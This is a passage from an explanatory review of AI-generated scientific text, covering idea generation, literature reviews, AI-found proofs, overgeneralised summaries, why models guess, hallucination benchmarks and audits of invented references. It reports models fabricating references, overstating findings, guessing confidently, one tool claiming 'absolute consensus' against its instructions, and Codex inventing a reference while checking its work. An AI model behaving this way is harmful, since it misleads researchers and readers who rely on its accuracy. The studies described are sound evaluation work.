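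These studies used models from 2024. Jiang used an even weaker one, Llama 3.3, and found that its ideas improved considerably when it was given retrieved papers. Of 100 ideas based on retrieved papers, 81 closely matched a paper published in the following 30 months, compared with 42 of 100 ideas based on a topic name alone. The AI judge nevertheless rated the ideas based on a topic name as more novel. Among the ideas based on papers, those it rated more novel tended to score lower on later success (correlation −0.29).

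Jiang takes this as a sign that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. That may be right, but some negative correlation is to be expected when ideas are scored on how closely they resemble what other people later published. The model's training data also ran to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict, so some of the matches may have come from that data.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) presents a more recent system that turns generated ideas into code, runs hundreds of them in parallel and uses the results to teach the model to propose more effective ones. With two Claude 4.5 models, it ran over 90% of the ideas in one of its settings. Getting an idea to run is much easier than getting it to succeed, but a model that learns from results is rewarded less for ideas that only sound exciting.

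### The same idea many times

Si and colleagues used an agent to generate 4,000 short ideas for each topic. Only about 200 of them were distinct, even though the model was given the titles of its earlier ideas and instructed not to repeat them.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for a subtler kind of repetition in newer models and on a much larger scale. They extracted the central ideas of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of the earlier work behind each paper and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, sorted the ideas by the kind of research gap each was meant to fill. Connecting separate literatures or methods was the aim of 12.1% of the human ideas, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the generated ideas, depending on the model.

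To measure how evenly ideas were spread over the seven kinds of gap, the team used normalised entropy. This is the average information content of an idea's category, divided by its maximum:

H = −Σ p log₂(p) / log₂(7)

Here p is the share of ideas in each category, and the sum runs over all seven. A value of 1 means an even spread, and 0 means every idea is in the same category. The human ideas scored 0.93, and the models' ideas scored between 0.55 and 0.76.

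Chen and colleagues told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which may have invited proposals to connect them, but they report that other wordings gave similar results. Two further tests make it unlikely that the models only needed more information or more reasoning. The two models given summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts came no closer to the human pattern. Letting a model reason at length before answering made it more repetitive, and for Qwen3-8B, a small model, the share of connecting ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1%.

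Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a partial exception. On automatic scores, it identified precise obstacles slightly better than the human papers and used less boilerplate, but it still favoured the same kind of idea as the other models. Generality and sameness are therefore separate problems, and newer models seem to have made more progress on generality. A researcher who asks for one idea may get a useful one, but if thousands of researchers in a field ask the same few models, they could end up with many versions of one project.

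In a study by Si, Chu and colleagues, an AI judge classified 78.4% of their agent's ideas as mainly combining elements of the papers the agent had been given. In a sample of 20 that people checked by hand, 17 of the agent's ideas did this and none of the corresponding human ideas did.

Editing may also make texts more alike. In tests by Da Silva and colleagues, language models brought the weakest abstracts up to about average and made the best ones worse. Human editors also tended to make the best passages worse, so part of the effect may be the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the middle.

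### Literature reviews: synthesis or list

Language models can write literature reviews that lack analysis, even though the task should suit them because everything it needs is already in print. For *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, write 20 reviews on AI in education. Two researchers rated all 20 as at least "good" on a 75-point scale, but found that many described one study after another without analysing them. A review of ethics and bias in education included a sentence on a set of challenges for AI in the computer game StarCraft. When the model received more source text at once, its reviews cited more relevant work but were more repetitive. Chaudhry works for ResearchPal, which sells a tool for writing literature reviews, so the criticisms are perhaps more credible than the good ratings.

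Al Kalbani and colleagues tested much stronger models on a literature they knew thoroughly. They gave the 102 Spanish plume articles to three tools, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5, and asked for a critical synthesis on ten themes. Two experts scored the results without knowing which tool had written each text. Both rated accuracy above insight for every tool. The independent expert gave the tools 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight, and called the texts "fine, but quite uninsightful".

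The other expert, who had led the human review, scored Claude much higher, at 4.3 for accuracy and 4.2 for insight. The two experts' insight scores for the same text thus differed by nearly two points out of five. They did not score a human synthesis under the same conditions, so it is unclear what a competent human would have received.

In a separate task, all three tools had trouble distinguishing what mattered. When identifying the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in depth, they found them all but also included 40% to 79% of the articles that mention it only in passing. When asked where the literature agreed, all three gave answers that were more confident than the articles justified, and one claimed "absolute consensus" although the prompt had forbidden such claims without evidence. None of the answers mentioned that Spain lies on the path of air travelling from Africa, which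 is central to the debate about where the plume originates.

Al Kalbani and colleagues partly blame their own prompt, which penalised unsupported statements but did not reward justified interpretations. This is a milder form of the choice in the sepsis example. The tools had the articles, but an interpretation that goes beyond any single article always risks being wrong, so the instructions made a summary the safest answer.

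The choice of sources also matters. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers gave one model the same prompt with two sets of papers. The review was "mainstream, technocratic, politically neutral" when the model had chosen the papers, and fundamentally different when the researchers had chosen them. Some of the blandness of an AI-written review may therefore come from the search for papers rather than the writing.

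### Discoveries that no expert had made

In 2026 AI systems also produced results that were not platitudes. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. The agents proved that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours.

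The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November, along with versions for Lean. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Their definitions look almost alike, and there are fast methods for the determinant, but VP ≠ VNP means that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. This had been an open conjecture since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it was "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

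These proofs refute the claim that AI cannot produce new knowledge. They are specific, were new to every expert, and are better supported than almost anything in an ordinary journal. They also show that a system built on predicting text can produce results far beyond the typical statements in its training data.

For Navier–Stokes, it is harder to say how much of the insight came from the agents. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been extending a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa towards the same result, with help from AI. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says it found no influence from Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool.

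An earlier result is less open to this doubt. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a function all lie on one line. The employee left every mathematical choice to Claude, which proved that more than 66% of these points lie on the line, up from about 42%.

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a less complete example from biology. As described in Nature in 2026, it proposed hypotheses about treatments. Human collaborators then tested them in the laboratory and supplied the evidence needed to turn a hypothesis into a finding.

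All of these systems did a great deal of work that readers never see. For the 66% result, Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 subordinate agents and wrote some 31 million tokens of mathematics. Human reviewers and Lean then examined the argument. A system that can test its specific claims may make thousands of wrong ones and discard them, so the reader sees only the one that survived. A model that writes a paragraph from a single prompt, with no data and no check, is still limited to a safe generality or a risky guess, as in the sepsis example. The discoveries of 2026 therefore don't refute the narrower complaint that text written without research behind it is often empty.

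Even within one system, claims tend to be more reliable when they can be checked against something. Kosmos, a 2025 AI agent, reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code per investigation. In a sample described by Gusev and Bernal Neira, experts found 85.5% of its statements about data analysis accurate, but only 57.9% of those that combined findings.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran an experiment in which they gave groups of commercially available coding agents a field to work in and access to papers and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and they describe much of the output as the kind of incremental advance that fills most scientific careers. They estimate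 that a full review would take them months, so it is not yet known how much of the material is new or correct.

### Proof and understanding

A computer-checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, but it may not help anyone understand why. OpenAI's report on Navier–Stokes is 166 pages long. If an insight has to help explain or predict, a proof that no one has understood is at best an incomplete insight.

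Mathematicians have said more about how such proofs affect their field than about whether the proofs convey understanding. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Terence Tao has argued that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting the community to accept them. On that view, the work that produces understanding still has to be done after a machine finds a proof. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration in September 2026 that called AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics". They object to how the companies use the problems, so their objection would apply even to a proof that everyone found illuminating.

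Buckmaster, who had worked on these problems with AI for about a year, wrote that a mathematician and a language model could now do all this work in a month. He considered this, and what it meant for training students, refereeing papers and deciding what deserves a person's attention, more important than the results.

People can also come to understand a result after it has been proved. Human mathematicians read and condensed Claude's argument about the Riemann hypothesis, and an independent proof later reached the same bounds by a different method. The first two papers on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction take it as given and examine what it depends on, a step towards explaining why the equations break down.

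## The kinds of factual error in generated scientific text

In the sepsis example, a model that had not seen the trial's results could only guess at a specific figure. Generated text can also get facts wrong when the correct ones are in the prompt. An invented trial illustrates the main kinds of error. Researchers give two doses of a new drug to 240 women over 60, and blood pressure falls by 8 points on the high dose and 3 points on the low dose. A language model then writes the paper from these results.

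| Kind of error | Example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with established knowledge | "High blood pressure protects against stroke" | An expert, or a reader who looks it up |
| Conflict with a supplied source | The prompt includes an earlier study that lasted 26 weeks, and the text gives 52 | Software for numbers, a careful reader for meaning |
| Internal inconsistency | The abstract mentions 240 women and the methods section 204 | Software for numbers, a careful reader for arguments |
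| Overgeneralisation | "The drug lowers blood pressure in adults" | Software can flag the wording, but an expert must judge the evidence |
| Outdated or retracted finding | The discussion relies on a trial that a journal has retracted | Software for retractions, an expert for outdated findings |
| Non-existent reference | The text cites an article that nobody wrote | Software |
| Misattributed number | The text reports the 8-point fall for the low dose | Software, if it has the original data |

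Conflicts with established knowledge and with a source are both external inconsistencies, because the text contradicts something outside itself. An error can be of more than one kind. If the text's own results table gives the 8-point fall for the correct dose, the misattributed number is also an internal inconsistency.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser division, common in research on language models, between errors that contradict the user's prompt and errors that contradict the training data or the outside world. A reader can find the first kind by comparing the output with the prompt, but needs outside knowledge to find the second.

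### Which errors software can find

Non-existent references are the easiest errors to catch automatically, because software can search for each title in databases of published work. A match shows only that the work exists, so someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

Misattributed numbers are much harder to find because they are real and usually plausible. Software can trace them only if the researchers have recorded which data or run produced each reported number. Without that record, even an expert may be unable to tell that a number belongs to a different dose.

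Recognizing a conflict with established knowledge generally takes an expert. The main exception is formal mathematics, where the proof assistant Lean can check every step of a proof. No comparable tool exists for a claim about blood pressure, which has to be checked against studies of patients.

Overgeneralisation is hard to classify as a factual error because the broader claim may be true. If a trial included only women over 60, "the drug lowers blood pressure in adults" overstates its result, even if other trials have established the claim. Software can detect that "women over 60" has become "adults", but deciding whether the broader claim is justified takes knowledge of the field.

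### Findings stated too broadly

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested how often models broaden the claims they summarise. The study used 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and half from journals covering many sciences, such as *Nature*. The 100 articles all reported clinical studies.

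The study counted three changes of wording as overgeneralisation:

- **From a specific group to a whole category.** A trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, with no mention of the dose, the duration or the placebo.
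- **From the past tense to the present.** One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats. In ChatGPT's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- **From a description to a recommendation.** An abstract stated that its findings had implications for government communicators. Claude 2 wrote that communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

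Two experts labelled every text as general or restricted. A text counted as general if it made even one broad statement about the results. A third researcher, who did not know which texts were generated, labelled 100 of the texts and largely agreed with the experts.

The table shows the share of texts with a broad conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts, the only set that all ten models summarised. One prompt was a plain request for a summary, and another added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

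| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Llama 2 | 51% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

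Peters and Chin-Yee mostly report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They give an odds ratio of about 39 for Llama 3.3, but the share of texts with a broad conclusion rose from 20% to 89%, a factor of about 4.5.

None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share was double that of the originals, and with only 100 abstracts, the test could easily miss a real difference of that size.

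The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new studies for other experts. Their conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same 100 articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high as for the human summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that specialists writing for specialists are a demanding comparison. A university press office, which has reasons to exaggerate, might have done worse than these experts.

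The most surprising result is that asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.11 to 3.26, so the true effect could be small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that the request produced longer summaries, which had more chances to include at least one broad statement. The analysis did not adjust for length. The study also tried only one wording of the request, so it doesn't show that every such instruction has this effect.

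Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, had a clearer effect. At a temperature of 0, the most predictable setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many chatbots do not let users change the temperature.

Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The table supports this for ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and the share rose with each version of Claude. But ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek, both tested in March 2025, did better than GPT-4 Turbo on the simple request. Differences between developers seem at least as large as any trend over time.

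### Are abstracts a fair standard?

Abstracts are a doubtful standard for accuracy because scientists overgeneralise too. By the study's own criteria, 108 of the 200 abstracts contained a broad conclusion, including 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and 88 of the other 100. House style probably explains much of this gap, since top medical journals often prefer the past tense. Some of what the study counts as error in medical summaries may therefore be a change from one journal's style to another's.

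Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the generalisations in the original texts were justified. They argue that a user who asks for a summary should get the text's claims at their original strength. This is reasonable, but it means the study measured faithfulness to the source rather than truth.

The examples also differ a lot in seriousness. The change of tense in the coffee summary would mislead few readers. DeepSeek's summary of a study on a procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb is more worrying. The abstract concluded that the procedure was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully. DeepSeek called it "safe and effective" and claimed "significant benefits in amputation-free survival", and a doctor might act on those claims. In the main percentages, each of these summaries counts as one overgeneralisation.

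All ten models are now old, so their percentages should not be applied to the models of late 2026. There is some sign that overstatement has persisted, since the tools that Al Kalbani and colleagues tested in 2026 expressed too much confidence about where studies of the Spanish plume agreed. That test covered one topic and did not count changes of wording, so it cannot show whether the problem has become more or less common.

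### Why models guess

A model can overgeneralise even when the source is in its prompt. Many other errors occur when a model lacks a fact and guesses instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues explain why models guess so often. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Part of their explanation concerns the initial training on text. Producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one, because a model that produces only true statements must in effect have rejected the false ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical result. Suppose a model has to sort a collection of statements, half true and half false, and it sorts some share of them wrongly. Then, approximately,

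rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of wrongly sorted statements

The result holds when there are many more possible false answers than true ones and the model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things are true. Training to predict text tends to produce calibrated models, so it also tends to produce errors, even if every sentence in the training data is true.

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, and for every correct date there are 364 wrong ones that look just as plausible. For such arbitrary facts, the paper adapts a method of Alan Turing's to estimate the error rate. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many never appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

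The scientific literature is full of arbitrary facts, such as the number of patients in a little-known trial, the dose they received and the page on which the article begins. Each may appear once in the training data or not at all. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears many times. A model can therefore be accurate about famous results and inaccurate about the obscure ones that a specialist paper needs.

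Other errors arise because a model repeats falsehoods in its training data or is badly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it processes tokens rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and found the one D. Longer reasoning can fix such an error, but it cannot recover a birthday that was never in the training data.

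Whether such errors are inevitable depends on what counts as an error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid ever stating a falsehood by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible, because "I don't know" also fails to match the truth when a question has an answer. Kalai's standard, which counts only false statements as errors, is more useful for scientific writing because a gap in a draft does much less harm than an invented result.

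Later training could teach models to leave such gaps, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers compete on these scores, so they have a reason to build models that guess.

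They propose that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

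This argument about incentives doesn't measure how much of the guessing comes from tests. Human raters may also encourage it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences can reward a confident invention. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the same preference encourages overgeneralisation. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, provide some supporting evidence. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

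A model's built-in knowledge also stops at the end of its training. It cannot include a trial published the following month, and it still contains findings that later research overturned. So besides guessing, a model may confidently give an answer that used to be correct.

### How often current models guess

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describe a test that penalises guessing. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and engineering. Models cannot search for answers and are told to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then sorts the answers into four groups. For a question about the energy content of coke, a fuel made from coal, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts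 as not attempted.

The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed, in the sense of giving an incorrect answer:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

A model that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines the other 5 has a rate of 50%, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong.

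The rates of leading models differed widely in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

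The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. For some models, this score can be used to calculate the percentage of all questions they got wrong. The table marks calculated figures with "≈". The accuracy and net score of Claude Fable 5.2 come from the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate |
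|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | ≈12% | ≈57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈65% | ≈17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | ≈5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | ≈48% | ≈2% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 seems to guess on more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly, yet it gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 because it answers more of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon gives the fewest wrong answers of the four, but it answers only about half of the questions correctly. Argon is probably the most useful for a researcher who will check every question the model leaves unanswered. It also shows that a capable model does not have to guess often. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites earlier evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, which would help to explain how a developer could reduce guessing.

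A year earlier, Jackson and colleagues measured rates of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort and 64% for Grok 4. These are not directly comparable with the newer figures, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the test by removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and revising faulty ones. Recent events explain little of the guessing in 2025, since fewer than 2% of the original questions were about facts that first became available that year.

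The rates could be too high as a guide to scientific writing, because a model that can look things up will have fewer gaps to fill. They could also be too low, because the test tells models not to answer if they are unsure, and a researcher who requests a finished introduction seldom gives that instruction.

### Searching before writing

Retrieval is the most common way to give a model facts it lacks. The system searches a collection of papers for passages related to the question and adds the best matches to the prompt. The model then writes an answer that cites them. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) applied this approach to summarising scientific literature. An AI agent can repeat the cycle, reading some papers and then searching again for what is missing.

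Retrieval directly addresses two causes of error. It can supply papers newer than the model's training data, and it puts details that appeared once or never in that data into the prompt, where the model can copy them. The references also come from a real collection, so the model is less likely to make them up.

Jackson and colleagues point out that a model still needs some knowledge of a field to search it well, for instance to recognise its acronyms. A wrongly confident model may not search at all. Even when a model does search, it may choose poor sources, as the Bing chatbot did when it relied on Wikipedia for information about the Alpine Slavs.

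A model can find the right paper and still describe it inaccurately. In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, every model had the text it was summarising, and most still broadened the claims. Later models also make such errors, since the tools that produced overconfident text in the Spanish plume test had all the articles too. These errors can be harder to notice than an invented reference because the citation leads to a real and relevant paper, and a reader has to compare the claim with that paper to find them.

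Retrieval also doesn't help with a researcher's own unpublished results, because a literature search can't find which dose produced the 8-point fall in a trial that hasn't been published. Someone has to give the model the trial's data and check that it reports them correctly.

### Retracted papers

A search can also return a paper that a journal has retracted. Its text may look normal, particularly if the data were fabricated, so a model cannot rely on the text to identify such papers.

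Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B in 88%. When a model did correctly identify a retraction, the reason it gave was often wrong, even when it was detailed.

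The models rarely claimed that an article had been retracted when it had not. Among 34,070 unretracted articles, they made 28 such claims based on the title and abstract, and 55 based on the full text. These low counts are weak evidence of skill, since a model that always answered "not retracted" would have made no false claims. The models identified some retractions, so they had evidently learned something about them, but far too little for anyone to depend on.

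Ordinary use may be riskier than these results suggest. High-profile retractions attract news coverage and comment, so they are more likely than obscure ones to appear in training data. Thelwall also asked directly about retraction, whereas a researcher who requests a literature review may not, and the model may then cite a retracted trial without mentioning the retraction.

The test used models that anyone can download, and it is weak evidence about systems with web access. Thelwall concludes that models have little ability to tell valid studies from retracted ones unless they check online. Software can make that check for every reference before a paper goes out. It won't catch a finding that later studies have overturned if the original paper was never retracted, because that paper carries no notice. Recognising that the finding no longer holds requires knowledge of the later studies.

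## References to works that do not exist

Non-existent references are the best-measured errors in generated scientific text, because a cited work either exists or it doesn't. Researchers have searched databases for more than 100 million references. But measurement is still difficult, and two large audits from May 2026 reported rates that differ by a factor of about 65 for much the same biomedical literature.

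### How a model assembles a reference

A reference lists authors, title, journal and year in a fixed form. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GhostCite* that a model writing a reference from memory fills in this form with names, phrases and journals that often occur together in the field. Each part may be probable given the others, but no step checks that they belong to one real work. For example, a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the Journal of Software Engineering, but Xu and colleagues found no trace of the cited work.

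Other non-existent references are distorted versions of real works. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls them chimeric. One survey cites ContrastiveMix as a long conference paper by Lin, Chen and Liu on understanding spoken language. The real paper is a short one from the same conference, by Do, Lee and Hwang, on information retrieval. A reader who recognises the method and the conference may not notice the error.

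References to recent works are the most likely to be invalid. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references, 28% of those dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models make more errors about facts that are rare in their training data, since a famous older paper appears there many times.

### How often models invent references

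In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of the references in a set of short literature reviews and GPT-4 18%. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, cites that result and compares ten later models, mostly small or mid-sized and all without web access. They produced 69,557 references on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Software looked for each reference in three databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100:

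score = 0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × agreement on the year

A reference that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated, but a real paper with a slightly wrong title or author list can easily score that low. In a sample of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, 71 were real. A cut-off of 65 therefore better identifies works that do not exist. The table shows the rates at both cut-offs for six of the models.

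| Model | Scored below 80 | Scored below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's small model improved from one generation to the next, while Anthropic's got slightly worse.

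These rates probably understate the risk for someone who asks a model for references, because the totals apparently include references that the models picked from lists of real papers. When the models had to recall references themselves, 55.0% of references to foundational works and 74.1% of references to recent works scored below 80. Naser found no invented references in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request any, but those prompts told the models not to cite anything. The result therefore doesn't support Naser's conclusion that models invent references only on request.

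The most useful result is that a reference is more likely to be real when several models produce it. The databases contained 16.5% of the titles that only one model produced, 87.4% of those that two produced, and 95.6% of those that three or more produced. Repetition was also informative when one model answered the same question three times. Of the references that appeared in only one of the three answers, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Invented references tend to change from one attempt to the next because, unlike real works, they have no consistent trace in the training data.

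Some of this agreement may come from the supplied lists, since models that select from the same real papers will often select the same ones. The filter also favours famous papers, so a researcher who uses it will lose obscure but real and potentially valuable works that only one model cited.

Xu and colleagues measured much higher rates in computer science, from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. GPT-5's rate was 51%, although a smaller version of the model had a far lower rate in Naser's test. The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, whereas Xu and colleagues asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references at a time. If a model can produce only six real references on a narrow topic, it has to invent the rest to reach the required number.

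Systems that search before they write can do much better. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), ChatGPT Deep Research, a 2025 tool, invented no references, though only 78% of its references were free of errors. For *Is This the Real Life?* (2026), Stringhini and Blackburn asked two coding agents in early 2026 to write a survey paper on abuse in social networks. Claude Opus 4.5 got 3 of 53 references wrong and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 got 6 of 50 wrong, counting real titles with false authors as errors. When asked to check their work, Claude corrected all but one of its errors, while Codex corrected one and invented another reference. Two documents are too few to establish an error rate, and both models are now out of date.

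### An audit of 111 million references

Tests of models cannot show how many non-existent references get past authors and into papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated this from 2.5 million papers. They worked in five steps:

1. They extracted 111 million references and searched for each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of them.
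2. GPT-4o-mini removed entries that were probably not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. A second attempt at extracting the titles cut it to 1.54%.
4. They searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if it turned up a clear match or several papers that cited the same title.
5. They compared the share that remained unmatched with the share before language models came into wide use.

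The last step is needed because some unmatched references are real. Databases miss some works, and software misreads some titles. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as the normal error of their method and attributed only the excess to hallucination:

estimated rate = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

If 1.0% of references had gone unmatched before 2023 and 1.3% did now, the estimate would be 0.3%. The team used a regression, but the idea is the same. The method estimates how many references do not exist but does not identify them.

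| Collection | References examined | Estimated rate per reference, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities preprints) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 19.2 million, from a 10% sample of papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

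SSRN has by far the highest rate, but nearly two thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, which contains many more references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 non-existent references in the four collections for all of 2025. Their data end in August, so they assume that the trend continued until December.

Zhao and colleagues consider the estimate a lower bound, partly because their matching allows small errors in titles. The Google Scholar step also counts a non-existent reference as real if several papers copy it, and they found that such entries were becoming more common.

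Non-existent references are spread thinly over many papers. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 1.4 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.02 points. On SSRN, the increases were 7.4 and 2.0 points, so heavily affected papers are a larger part of the problem there. The overall pattern suggests many authors accepting a model's suggestions without checking each one, rather than a few submitting wholly invented reference lists.

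The papers with non-existent references tend to come from small teams and less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27%. By 2025, these authors were publishing much more than before and had largely caught up.

Many of the credited authors don't exist either. When an invented reference on arXiv did name a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors credited in comparable real references. Well-known names are common in training data, so a model is likely to generate them. The real references in the affected papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. This skew could matter more than the invented references, because there are many more real ones.

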